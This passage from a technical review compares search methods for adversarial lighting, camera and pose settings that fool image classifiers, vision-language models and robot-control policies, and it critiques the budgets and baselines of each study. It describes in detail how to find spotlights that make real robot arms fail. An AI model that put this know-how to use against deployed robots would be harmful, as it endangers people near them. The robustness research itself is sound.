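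The supplement reports two other black-box attacks on the seven-parameter search. SPSA, which estimates a gradient by changing all the parameters at once in random directions, reached 56%. Boundary Attack reached 59%, hardly better than random search. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. This finds small changes, which have no special value when every setting in the range is allowed. The supplement gives no evaluation count for either attack, so their budgets may have differed from those of the other methods.

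### How ASD combines sampling with gradient steps

Each round of ASD begins like a generation of CMA-ES, by drawing settings from a normal distribution with mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $C$. It then improves every setting with a few PGD steps before scoring it:

$$p_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m}, C), \qquad p_i \leftarrow \Pi_S\left(p_i + \alpha \nabla_p L(\theta, R(x,p_i), y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the gradient step and $\Pi_S$ moves any setting that has left the allowed range back into it. The program keeps the settings with the highest losses, gives each a weight $w_i$ proportional to its loss, and updates the distribution:

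$$C \leftarrow \sum_i w_i (p_i - \mathbf{m})(p_i - \mathbf{m})^\top, \qquad \mathbf{m} \leftarrow \mathbf{m} + \eta \sum_i w_i (p_i - \mathbf{m})$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $C$ uses the old mean. After the last round, the program returns the most harmful setting from any round.

The gradient steps in ASD change which samples rank highest. Suppose one sample has a loss of 0.5 but lies on the slope of a peak at 2.6, while another has a loss of 0.9 in a flat region. CMA-ES ranks the second sample higher and moves away from the peak. In ASD, the gradient steps may raise the first sample's loss to 1.8 before ASD scores it, so the distribution moves towards the peak.

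ASD lacks some properties of standard CMA-ES. In the earlier fog and sun example, the three best losses were 2.6, 1.9 and 1.4. Hansen's rank-based weights for them are 64%, 29% and 8%, whereas ASD's are 44%, 32% and 24%. Adding the same constant to every loss would change ASD's weights. ASD also updates the distribution with samples that the gradient has moved, although the usual CMA-ES updates assume normally distributed samples. This may matter little over eight rounds.

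More seriously, if the formula for $C$ is taken literally, the cloud would flatten into at most seven directions in a 17-parameter space, because each round has only seven samples. Venkatesh and colleagues describe their formulas as a simplified version of CMA-ES, so their program may keep part of the old matrix.

Gradient steps work only for parameters that have a usable gradient, but the hybrid method, ASD, can search the others by sampling. In a second experiment, Venkatesh and colleagues pasted a patch of 4 by 4 pixels onto small photographs, choosing its position and colours. ASD searched for the position with CMA-ES and for the colours with PGD. With about 50 evaluations it cut accuracy to 22%, compared with 28% for PGD from random starts and 52% for CMA-ES alone, which had to find the colours by sampling too. If a renderer has no gradient for any parameter, ASD reduces to a form of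 CMA-ES, and the relevant result from the traffic signs is 53%, not 46%.

### The computation behind 225 evaluations

The budget in the traffic-sign experiment favours the methods that use gradients, because it counts each forward pass, which renders the image and runs the classifier, but not the backward pass that computes the gradient. PGD from random starts used 45 starts with four gradient steps each. This makes 225 evaluations only if each gradient step and the final score count as one evaluation each, since $45 \times (4 + 1) = 225$. ASD used seven samples, three gradient steps and eight rounds, which makes $7 \times (3 + 1) \times 8 = 224$ evaluations by the same count.

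The backward pass can take as long as the forward pass or several times longer. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training with ten forward passes and one backward pass per image takes about six times as long as training with one of each, which implies that the two passes take similar time. A gradient step then takes as much computation as two evaluations. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives a higher estimate of four to five evaluations per gradient. If the true figure is between two and five, ASD used the equivalent of about 390 to 900 evaluations, and PGD from random starts used 405 to 945.

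On this basis, with seven parameters, ASD's saving over random search falls from elevenfold to between threefold and sixfold. PGD from random starts saves at most a factor of 2.6 and perhaps almost nothing. If CMA-ES also improves by four points per doubling, it would reach 45% to 50% with as much computation as ASD, so ASD's advantage over it may disappear. With 17 parameters, ASD leads CMA-ES by 12 points, which the extra computation is less likely to explain.

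The same correction applies to the large grids. At about 15,300 counted evaluations, the grid with PGD beat the plain grid by eight points, which Venkatesh and colleagues take as evidence that gradients are locally meaningful. Its 2,187 starting points each had six gradient steps, so it used 1.7 to 4 times as much computation as the plain grid. If each doubling of computation adds four points, the extra computation would add three to eight points.

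### Gradients from a single start

PGD does much worse when it has only one starting point. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks that rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width and height. PGD took 200 steps from one random setting. Random search tried ten random settings. Grid search tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles.

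On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ten random draws cut accuracy from 93% to 20%, while PGD left it at 63%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, ten random draws left accuracy at 48% and PGD left it at 63%. The gradient steps seem to have achieved nothing on either set, since a single random rotation and shift left accuracy at 61% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, PGD did help, lowering accuracy to 80% compared with 94% after one random change, but ten random draws lowered it further, to 73%.

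PGD did worse than the full grid search despite using a similar amount of computation. At two to five evaluations per gradient step, 200 steps take as much computation as 400 to 1,000 evaluations. The grid lowered accuracy to 3% on CIFAR-10, 31% on ImageNet and 26% on the digits. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* confirmed in 2019 that grid search finds more of these failures than first-order methods.

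The gap between ten draws and the grid depends on how rare the harmful settings are. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, accuracy was 80% under ten draws and 59% under the grid. Ten draws are a strong attack on an ordinary classifier, but they overstate this classifier's robustness by at least 21 points.

A more recent experiment found the same weakness in gradient methods. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a vision system against camera roll, which imitates the effect of turbulence on an aircraft. The search varies only the roll angle, within limits that range from ±2° to ±30°. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, got stuck in local maxima and did not beat random search. GeoRobust, a black-box method, divides the range into parts and uses a bound on the slope of the loss to decide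 where to search. It found worse angles than APGD and random search at every limit.

This supports global search over a single gradient run, but one parameter is too easy a case to justify a complex method, since a grid with steps of 0.1° covers the widest range with 601 settings. The result is consistent with the one for traffic signs, where PGD improved on random search by taking four steps from each of 45 starts. Gradients seem useful for reaching a nearby maximum but poor at choosing which maximum to pursue. An engineer with a differentiable renderer should therefore prefer many short runs to one long run.

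### Finite differences on object poses

In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues compared random search with two gradient-based methods. For each of 30 objects, they searched over three position parameters and three rotation angles. The attack had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often and ran 50 trials per label.

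For the median pair of object and label, finite differences reached the chosen label in 92% of trials and random search in 78%. Finite differences also gave that label a higher median probability, 0.41 compared with 0.29. Alcorn and colleagues conclude that finite differences are substantially more effective.

Random search and the gradient method ran for the same number of iterations but used different numbers of queries. Each trial started with a scan of 300 random poses. Random search then drew 100 more, for a total of 400 queries. The gradient method also took 100 steps, but it represents each angle by its sine and cosine and so has nine numbers to vary. This requires 18 renders per step, for a total of 2,100 queries.

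If every random draw has the same chance of success, a search that succeeds in 78% of trials with 400 draws would succeed in more than 99.9% with 2,100. With the same number of queries, random search would probably have had the higher success rate. This estimate applies only to this experiment, because the labels were ones that random search was known to find. Finite differences might still produce errors with higher confidence, since they keep improving a pose after the label has changed.

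The other gradient came from a differentiable renderer that smooths the jumps between pixels by linear interpolation. Attacks using it reached the chosen label in only 32% of trials, though Alcorn and colleagues caution that this figure is not directly comparable with the other two. They found the renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy. It also produced poorer images and was several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer, so attacking through it would have been a bad use of time even with a much higher success rate.

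*MeshAdv* computes an attack in a differentiable renderer and then transfers it to a closed renderer. This makes sense for changes to an object's shape, because its surface may have thousands of vertices. With three or seven parameters, the differentiable renderer is less necessary, because the engineer can score settings directly in the closed renderer and avoid weakening the attack in transfer.

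### Bayesian optimization against random draws

The main comparison for Bayes-Attack did not include random search over the same grid. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) includes this baseline for a different perturbation. The attack adds a pattern of Perlin noise, which graphics programs use to imitate textures such as clouds and marble. Four parameters control the pattern, and no pixel changes by more than 16 of its 256 brightness levels. The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the Inception-v3 classifier.

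With a limit of 100 queries per image, Bayesian optimization fooled the classifier on 91.6% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Random search reached the same rate with 1,000 draws. L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature, used finite differences to estimate gradients and restarted whenever it converged. It reached only 71.7% with 100 queries and 86.5% with 1,000, because it wasted queries on poor local optima.

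Successful attacks took an average of 7.0 queries with Bayesian optimization and 36.3 with random search, which the paper describes as a fivefold improvement. The two averages are not directly comparable, because for random search the paper divides the 1,000 patterns by the number that work on a given image. If only one pattern works, this gives 1,000 queries, but trying the patterns in random order without repeats would find it after about 500 on average. If $m$ of the 1,000 patterns work, the first success comes after an average of $1001/(m+1)$ queries, which is between half of $1000/m$ and $1000/m$. The comparable average for random search is therefore between 18 and 36, so Bayesian optimization reduces the number of queries by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2.

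Including failed attacks, Bayesian optimization used about 15 queries per image and random search used 100 to 117. Much of this difference comes from the query limits, because random search used its full 1,000 queries on each failure, while Bayesian optimization was limited to 100. An engineer could lower the limit for random search too. The paper gives no success rate for random search with 100 queries, so the two methods' success rates can't be compared at that limit. Raising the limit for Bayesian optimization from 100 to 1,000 only increased its success rate to 92.8%.

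The choice of perturbation mattered at least as much as the choice of search. A bandit attack, which estimates gradients over the whole image, reached 73.6% with 1,000 queries, well below random Perlin noise. With 10,000 queries it reached 96.9%, higher than any of the Perlin attacks. Searching only the four Perlin parameters makes failures easy to find but excludes some of them.

The advantage of Bayesian optimization was less clear in a search for one noise pattern to apply to every image. Bayesian optimization searched on samples of 50 to 500 photographs and converged within 100 fitness evaluations. The patterns it found made the classifier wrong on 70% to 73% of the 5,000 test images, including the 22% it misclassified without noise. Among 1,000 random patterns, the best 2% also reached 70% or more. Random search needs 50 draws on average to find one of those, and 149 for a 95% chance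 of finding one, so Bayesian optimization with up to 100 evaluations saved few evaluations or none.

Small samples also inflated the measured error rate. With 50 photographs, the best pattern had an error rate of 78.0% on the sample but 71.4% on the test images. With 125, L-BFGS found a pattern with a slightly higher error rate on the test images than Bayesian optimization did, 71.5% against 70.2%.

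### Bayesian optimization in simulated scenes

*SADA* (2018) compares methods on rendered street scenes with eight parameters, including camera distance and the directions of the camera and light. The target was YOLOv3, a network that locates and labels objects. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the correct label was at most 0.3. Each method had to produce a distribution of bad settings rather than a single worst one. Its score was the share of successful attacks among 250 samples from that distribution, averaged over 12 kinds of object.

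Settings drawn uniformly, with no search, succeeded 45.7% of the time. Bayesian optimization ran for 10,000 steps using expected improvement, then fitted a mixture of normal distributions to its last 1,000 settings, and reached 56.1%. *SADA*'s method, BBGAN, drew 20,000 random settings, kept the worst 100 and trained a neural network to generate similar ones. It reached 74.5%, or 80.5% after further rounds that used more renders.

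These budgets are unequal, and the methods also fit different kinds of distribution. A mixture of normal distributions fitted to the same worst 100 of 20,000 random settings is a fairer comparison, and it reached at most 49.0%. Bayesian optimization did seven points better with half the renders, but it was still worse than uniform draws for aeroplanes, benches and cars.

Another discrepancy makes even this gain doubtful. Of the full set of 20,000 uniform settings per object, 37.1% fooled the detector, compared with 45.7% of the fresh uniform draws. The two figures should agree to within a percentage point or two, but the unexplained gap of 8.6 points is larger than the advantage of Bayesian optimization over the mixture fitted to random settings.

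BBGAN's higher score also does not mean that it found worse conditions. On parameters scaled from −1 to 1, uniform draws have a standard deviation of about 0.58. The standard deviation was 0.54 for the settings from Bayesian optimization, which covered most of the range, and 0.12 for BBGAN's. A method could score 100% by repeating one reliable failure, and BBGAN's narrow distribution partly resembles this. The result supports BBGAN as a generator of failures but provides little evidence about how many queries are needed to find the worst one.

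*SADA* also tested a simulated car with three parameters: camera height, camera pitch and a choice of weather. Each score took 15 minutes. The paper omits Bayesian optimization from this test because it is computationally demanding and sequential. A thousand queries in sequence would take more than ten days, and 10,000 would take over three months. Random search can run its queries in parallel, so with enough machines it could finish sooner even if it needed many more queries.

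*SADA* fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 random runs and, without a sequential search, chose the settings with the worst predicted scores. All of these settings made the car fail, compared with 8% to 48% of random settings, depending on the driving task. On the eight-parameter street scenes, the same procedure succeeded 45.3% of the time, no better than uniform draws. Noise is one likely reason, because each street scene used a randomly chosen object whose shape could have caused a low score. In the driving test, weather was the least important of the three parameters, and small changes in camera height and pitch caused most of the failures.

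### Results by method and budget

A stronger attack lowers robust accuracy and raises the other measures. Each gradient step counts as one evaluation in the rows for Venkatesh and colleagues.

| Experiment | Parameters | Method | Budget per search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2017, CIFAR-10 | 3 | Random search | 10 queries | 20% robust accuracy |
| | 3 | PGD, one start | 200 gradient steps | 63% |
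| | 3 | Grid search | 775 queries | 3% |
| Alcorn and colleagues, 2018 | 6 | Random search | 400 queries | 78% reach the chosen label |
| | 6 | Finite differences | 2,100 queries | 92% |
| *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2018 | 4 | Random search | 1,000 queries | 91.6% of images fooled |
| | 4 | L-BFGS | Up to 100 queries | 71.7% |
| | 4 | Bayesian optimization | Up to 100 queries | 91.6% |
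| *SADA*, 2018, street scenes | 8 | Random search, then a normal mixture | 20,000 queries | 49.0% of samples succeed |
| | 8 | Bayesian optimization, then a normal mixture | 10,000 queries | 56.1% |
| | 8 | BBGAN | 20,000 queries | 74.5% |
| Venkatesh and colleagues, 2023 | 7; 17 | Random search | 225 evaluations | 60%; 38% robust accuracy |
| | 7; 17 | CMA-ES | 225 evaluations | 53%; 32% |
| | 7; 17 | PGD, 45 random starts | 225 evaluations | 51%; 23% |
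| | 7; 17 | ASD | 224 evaluations | 46%; 20% |
| | 7 | Grid search | 16,384 evaluations | 35% |
| | 7 | Grid search with PGD | 15,309 evaluations | 27% |

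## Attacks on classifiers, vision-language models and robot policies

Five attack studies from 2021 to 2026 search over camera positions, lighting or object poses. They cover newer models than most of the search-method comparisons in the previous section, including models that control robot arms. Attack papers more often run one method against trained models and report how badly the models do than compare several methods. A misclassified image proves that a model can fail, but it doesn't show how many queries the search saved.

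### Failures a small camera move away

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, asked whether classifiers fail under the conditions they were trained in. They rendered about 0.5 million images, each showing a 3D object from one of 11 categories against a plain background. Ten parameters set the camera's position, aim, upward direction and field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, and 11 parameters set each light's position, aim, size and colour. They drew these parameters from the same ranges for the training and test images.

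Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and uses CMA-ES to sample settings around it. The search shifts towards settings that lower the probability of the correct category, and stops at the first misclassification or after 15 generations. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, moving the camera caused a misclassification for 71% of the starting images, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing the light caused one for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Each rate is an average over ten rounds of 20 images. If all 200 images were different, the 71% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

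Madan and colleagues don't give the population size. With Hansen's default, a camera search would use at most 150 queries and a light search at most 165 to 225, depending on the number of lights. They report no random search. A fair random baseline would draw the same number of settings from a small neighbourhood of the start. Ten independent draws from the whole range would include a failure 94% of the time, because ResNet18 misclassifies 25% of such images, but those draws may look nothing like the starting image. The first generation of CMA-Search already samples near the start on a small scale, so counting the failures found in that generation would show how much the later adaptation added.

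Two other results suggest that the failures are common and take little searching to find. Misclassified images were scattered across the camera's range with no clear pattern, so there was no especially bad region for a search to find. The success rate of CMA-Search also closely follows the classifier's ordinary error rate. For three transformer classifiers with 58% to 64% accuracy on random images, it found a nearby camera position that caused a misclassification for 85% or 86% of the starting images. For a network designed to resist shifts, which had 82% accuracy, it found one for only 45%.

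Redner, the renderer in this experiment, can differentiate the image with respect to camera and light. Madan and colleagues report that gradient descent through Redner still had trouble finding failures, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. Their finding is consistent with the poor results of single-start PGD on rotations and shifts, but they give no success rate or budget for the gradient method.

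The label comes from the 3D model, and the parameter ranges keep the object in view. Nobody tested whether people could still name the objects. Most failures probably don't come from unrecognizable images, because the changes are small on average, though the ranges allow upside-down objects and nearly black lights.

Madan and colleagues also tested CMA-Search on artificial data, using classifiers that only had to tell points in one box from points in another. Unless the training set was very large, classifiers with over 99% accuracy on random points still had a failure near almost every starting point. The search could run for up to 1,500 generations, which is 18,000 queries for 20 parameters with the default population. If 0.1% of random points fail, 2,995 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so even on this data it is unclear that CMA-Search needed fewer queries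 than random sampling.

On the artificial data, robustness also varied widely between training runs. Repeated searches on one robust classifier found failures near 14% of points on average, but the average was 99% for classifiers trained on the same data from new initial weights. Researchers who test only one trained model per method could mistake this variation for an effect of the method.

For natural images, the search used a model that turns a photograph into views from slightly different camera positions. The search found views of ImageNet photographs that caused failures in ResNet18 and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These examples are evidence that such failures exist, but not of how common they are, because Madan and colleagues give no success rate for them and left out blurry views. They also caution that the new views may lie outside the training distribution. The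 published version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 71% and 42% figures and extends the findings to Co3D, a dataset of everyday objects photographed from many angles.

### Relighting photographs

*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) introduces the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) on vision-language models. ITA relights a photograph with IC-Light, a generative model, using three lights, each with its own horizontal position, vertical position, intensity and radius. CMA-ES searches these 12 parameters for each image.

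The search is supposed to maximize a score that combines the negative log-probability of the correct label with two penalties, one for visible differences from the original photograph and one for lights that are too close together. The printed formula adds the penalties, which would reward those differences and closely spaced lights. The program presumably subtracts them.

The search runs for up to 200 generations of 20 samples each, for a maximum of 4,000 queries per image. With 300 photographs in the test set, that makes up to 1.2 million relightings per model. If each relighting took one second, the full test would take about 14 days on one processor.

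Four versions of CLIP had to choose among 80 object names. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Lights chosen by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

The random column comes from lights generated without optimization, not from the worst of 4,000 draws, so it doesn't show how much better CMA-ES is than random search. If every photograph had the same 29% chance of fooling OpenCLIP under a random light, the worst of three draws would cut accuracy to 36%, well below the 46% that CMA-ES reached. If some photographs failed under every light and the rest under none, more random draws would not lower accuracy further. The effect of more draws is probably in between, as it was for Engstrom and colleagues'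 random rotations and shifts, where nine extra draws lowered accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the lighting, because IC-Light redraws the whole picture and may introduce artefacts or change details of the object. A useful control would relight each photograph to match its original lighting and measure accuracy again. To check realism, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. The originals scored 3.65, random relighting for OpenCLIP scored 2.56 and optimized relighting scored 2.11. They say that the attack leaves the content of the images unchanged, but they report no test in which people named the objects.

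The altered images also fooled models that write captions and answer questions, without further search. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered 68% of questions correctly on the original images, 59% under random lights and 48% under optimized lights. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same OpenAI CLIP image encoder that the search had attacked, so this is transfer to a closely related model. ITA includes no physical test.

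Success rates were highest with two lights, although the main experiments use three. This doesn't prove that CMA-ES failed to find the worst three-light setting, because the minimum intensity is 0.5 and the search therefore can't switch off the third light to reproduce the worst two-light setting.

### A coloured triangle of light

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use a genetic algorithm to place one coloured triangle of light on each image. Nine parameters set its position, size, colour and shape. The fitness function is

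$$\log P(y) - H$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of the correct label and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over all the labels. The algorithm minimizes this, so it favours triangles that lower confidence in the correct answer and spread the remaining probability over many wrong ones. With a population of 50 and up to 200 generations, a search can use 10,000 queries. It stops as soon as the top label is wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many queries successful searches took.

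On the same 300 photographs, the triangle cut accuracy to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI CLIP. These figures are all much lower than ITA's, but the two attacks change the image in different ways and the genetic algorithm could use up to 2.5 times as many queries, so the results don't show that it searches better than CMA-ES. Zhao and colleagues report no results for random triangles.

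They compare two fitness functions. Minimizing the probability of the correct label left OpenCLIP's accuracy at 44%, while a logarithmic version left it at 31%. Their algorithm picks parents by tournament selection, which compares a few candidates and keeps the best. Like CMA-ES, tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, which taking the logarithm doesn't change. If the logarithm is the only difference between the two functions, the searches should perform equally well. But the gap was 12 to 14 points on three of the four models, which is too large and consistent to be chance, so the searches probably differed in some other way. The choice of fitness function may therefore matter less than the comparison suggests.

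To preserve the label, Zhao and colleagues make the triangle half transparent and limit its size, so it covers at most about 5% of a square image. Most large objects remain recognizable, but the triangle could obscure a small one, and the paper doesn't report a test with people. The simulated triangle can also be dark, which projected light can't reproduce because it only brightens a surface.

The attack also worked in physical scenes. The team optimized triangles on video frames of real objects, projected matching light onto the scene and recorded videos of five to seven seconds. The models misclassified many of the frames and gave wrong captions and answers. OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy on the altered photographs but was among the less vulnerable models in the videos. The physical results are selected successes, so they can't establish an overall success rate or a reliable ranking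 of the models.

### When one query becomes a robot episode

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". To test one lighting condition, the search program has to run the robot through the task, because each action changes what the camera sees next. A small error may grow, or the robot may correct it. The search budget is therefore naturally counted in runs of the task, called episodes, rather than images.

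Episodes are slow to run, and the number of model calls per episode varies. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks that both robot studies below use, an episode can last up to 220 steps in one group of tasks and up to 520 in another. For the shorter tasks, a model that outputs one action at a time needs up to 220 calls per episode, while one that outputs 50 actions at once may need only five.

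The basic result is a pass or a fail. It is also noisy, because objects may start in different places and some models sample their actions at random. If a condition makes the robot fail with probability $q$, the failure rate measured over $n$ episodes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and five episodes, this is 22 percentage points. Suppose one light makes the robot fail 70% of the time and another 50%. If each gets five episodes, the worse light shows more failures in only 64% of comparisons. The two tie in 20%, and the milder light looks worse in 16%.

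The more conditions a search tries, the more likely it is that some will, by chance, look worse than they are. If a robot fails half the time under each of 300 lights and is tested for five episodes under each, it will fail all five under about nine of them. Unless the engineer tests the chosen light again on new episodes, the reported failure rate will be too high.

The two robot studies use continuous scores that also reflect near misses, as Boloor and colleagues did in their driving tests. The robot studies add a bonus for failure, because a robot can take a different route and still finish the task.

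### Object pose, light and patches in Eva-VLA

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate CMA-ES searches to vary an object's rotation (three parameters), a light's position, spread and intensity (four), and the position of an ordinary picture placed on the table (two). The score falls when the robot's actions point in the same direction as in an unaltered run, and rises sharply if the task fails. Each search scores ten settings per generation for 50 generations, so it needs at least 500 episodes if every setting gets its own.

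The table shows failure rates averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks. In each pair, the first number is for random settings and the second for optimized ones.

| Model | Unaltered | Rotation | Light | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56%; 83% | 38%; 63% | 33%; 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42%; 68% | 26%; 48% | 21%; 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5%; 88% | 12.5%; 34.5% | 14.3%; 63.8% |
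| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35%; 86% | 5%; 12% | 12%; 46% |

The random settings again show average damage, not the worst of 500 draws. Liu and colleagues conclude that optimization is strictly necessary to find the limits of a model's robustness, but this comparison can't support that. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 18% of the time under random rotations, 93% after 40 generations of the search and 98% at the end. If 18% of rotations always caused failure and the rest never did, 16 random rotations would have at least a 95% chance of including a harmful one. Random search would still need repeated episodes to confirm which rotations were harmful, but probably far fewer than 500 in total. It would need many more if only a few rotations nearly always caused failure and many others caused it occasionally.

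A further test suggests that the search had found a fairly small region of harmful rotations. When the team widened the final CMA-ES distribution tenfold, the failure rate in the same case fell from 98% back to 18%. The test doesn't show how many random draws it would take to find that region or another equally bad one.

Rotation causes the most failures, but it has the weakest check that the task stays possible. The program can turn an object to any orientation, and a robot can't put something into an upside-down bowl. Fine-tuning π0.5 on failures from the searches cut its average failure rate under optimized rotations from 85.8% to 56.8%, which suggests that at least some of the tasks were still possible. Light is better constrained, because its limits rule out completely overexposed or underexposed images. Optimized light raised π0.5's failure rate only from 4% to 12%, so not all the models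 are severely sensitive to this kind of light.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On one group of tasks, UniVLA failed in 11% of unaltered episodes, 12% of episodes under optimized light and 5% under random light, and random light is unlikely to have helped the robot that much.

Liu and colleagues also tested one task for each of the three kinds of change on a real robot arm. They report failures and jerky movements under all three, and illustrate them with examples. The tests show that these kinds of change can disrupt a real robot, but they don't measure how much worse an optimized setting is than a random one.

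### FLARE searches for a harmful spotlight

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, searched for a single spotlight that disrupts a robot across many tasks. Their method, FLARE, varies the light's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. A light's score is the average distance between the arm's path and its path under normal light, plus twice the distance between the two final positions, plus 5 if the task fails.

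FLARE uses a form of Bayesian optimization called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. Instead of fitting a Gaussian process to the scores, it splits past settings into a high-scoring group and the rest. It then estimates how densely each group fills the parameter range, and proposes a setting with a high value of

$$\frac{\ell(p)}{g(p)}$$

where $\ell$ is the density of the high-scoring group and $g$ is the density of the others. The split depends only on the ranking of the scores, so jumps do little harm, as in CMA-ES. In its usual form, the method models each parameter separately and so can't learn that, say, red light is harmful only from a low lamp.

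Watanabe and colleagues chose this method because Gaussian processes become slow as the number of scores grows. That is a weak reason here, because each search tried 300 lights at roughly one to three minutes per light, and fitting a Gaussian process to 300 scores is fast by comparison. Each search took 4 to 14 hours, which added between 4% and 12% to the 114 hours spent training the robot policy.

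The search scored each light on five of the ten tasks in a group, alternating between two sets of five. It ran one episode per task for each light, using 1,500 episodes in total. Alternating saves time but makes the scores harder to compare. If the same light causes failure in 90% of episodes on one set and 70% on the other, its score differs by one point on average depending on which set it gets.

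The main target was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Its success rates over 500 new episodes per task group were as follows.

| Task group | Normal light | Random lights | Optimized light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |

Optimization wasn't needed to find a light that made the robot fail often. Under random lights, the robot's success rate on LIBERO-Object averaged 7.8%, so it could reach 20% or more under at most 39% of lights. Three random lights would therefore include one with a success rate below 20% at least 94% of the time. The random test drew a new light for every episode, so it doesn't show how low the success rate would be under the worst of 300 random lights.

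The arm's movements are better evidence that the search achieved something. Under random lights, the largest deviation from the normal path in any counted episode was 54.7 cm on LIBERO-Object. Under the optimized light, the largest deviation within an episode averaged 75.2 cm. The other two groups of tasks show the same pattern. These figures cover only episodes that changed from success to failure, but that still leaves at least 408 random lights for LIBERO-Object and at least 180 for LIBERO-10. Lights that reliably cause such large deviations must therefore be rare, probably fewer than one in 136 and one in 60 respectively. Random search would need at least that many draws on average to find one, and perhaps many more. FLARE tried 300 lights, so these results don't establish that it needed fewer trials than random search would.

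FLARE also reduced OpenVLA's success rate, from 84.0% to 1.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on LIBERO-Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on LIBERO-10. Under Eva-VLA's optimized light, OpenVLA still succeeded 45% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial. FLARE's optimizer and its coloured light, which Eva-VLA's parameters don't include, are equally plausible explanations for its greater effect.

### Robust to light but blind to colour

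Watanabe and colleagues also trained a version of SmolVLA on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In simulation, the new policy succeeded under the optimized light in 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of episodes on the three groups of tasks, close to its results under normal light. The images therefore still contained enough information to do the tasks. However, if the team reused lights chosen to defeat the original policy, these figures may overstate how well the new policy would resist a light chosen against it.

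Tests on greyscale images showed that random changes of hue had made the new policy robust by teaching it to ignore colour. Its success rate was about the same as in colour, at 90.5% on LIBERO-Object, for example, while the original policy's fell to between 0% and 10%. Ignoring colour rarely hurts performance on the simulated tasks because the objects also differ in shape.

A real robot arm then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Under normal light, the original policy succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the colour-randomized policy in 48.8%. About 90% of the colour-randomized policy's failures involved the wrong ball. It would still have scored higher than the original policy on a test that measured only robustness to light.

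The proposed remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps hue fixed during training and randomizes the other four properties. On the same task, policies trained this way succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the attack, where the original policy succeeded in 21.3%. ChromaGuard worked less well for a second model, π0.5, which reached only 51.3% in normal light. Every failure involved the wrong ball, so the robot was choosing colours little better than chance. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's earlier training caused these errors, since the model often chose the wrong colour without any added augmentation too.

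ChromaGuard involves no search, although the paper calls it adversarial training. The paper states the usual inner maximization but replaces it with uniform random draws because maximizing would take too much computation for these models. ChromaGuard's success is therefore evidence for choosing the right range of random changes, not for training against optimized lights.

The attack also worked on a real robot. The team generated several candidate lights in the simulator, limited to red, green and blue, and kept the one that worked best on the real robot. On a task that didn't depend on colour, this light reduced the original SmolVLA policy's success rate from 67.5% to zero in 40 trials, and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%. The real-robot tests didn't include random lights, so some or most of this drop might occur under any strong coloured lamp.

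### Efficiency needs an equal-budget baseline

The budgets below are upper limits for attacks that can stop early. For CMA-Search, the figure assumes the default population for ten camera parameters.

| Attack | Search method | Budget per search | Random comparison | Evidence that the right answer survives | Test outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-Search | CMA-ES | About 150 queries | None | Parameters stay in the training range | New views synthesized from photographs |
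| ITA | CMA-ES | 4,000 queries | Unoptimized lights | Similarity penalty, ratings by GPT-4o | None; relit photographs only |
| Semantic lighting attack | Genetic algorithm | 10,000 queries | None | Limits on size and transparency | Selected videos of real objects |
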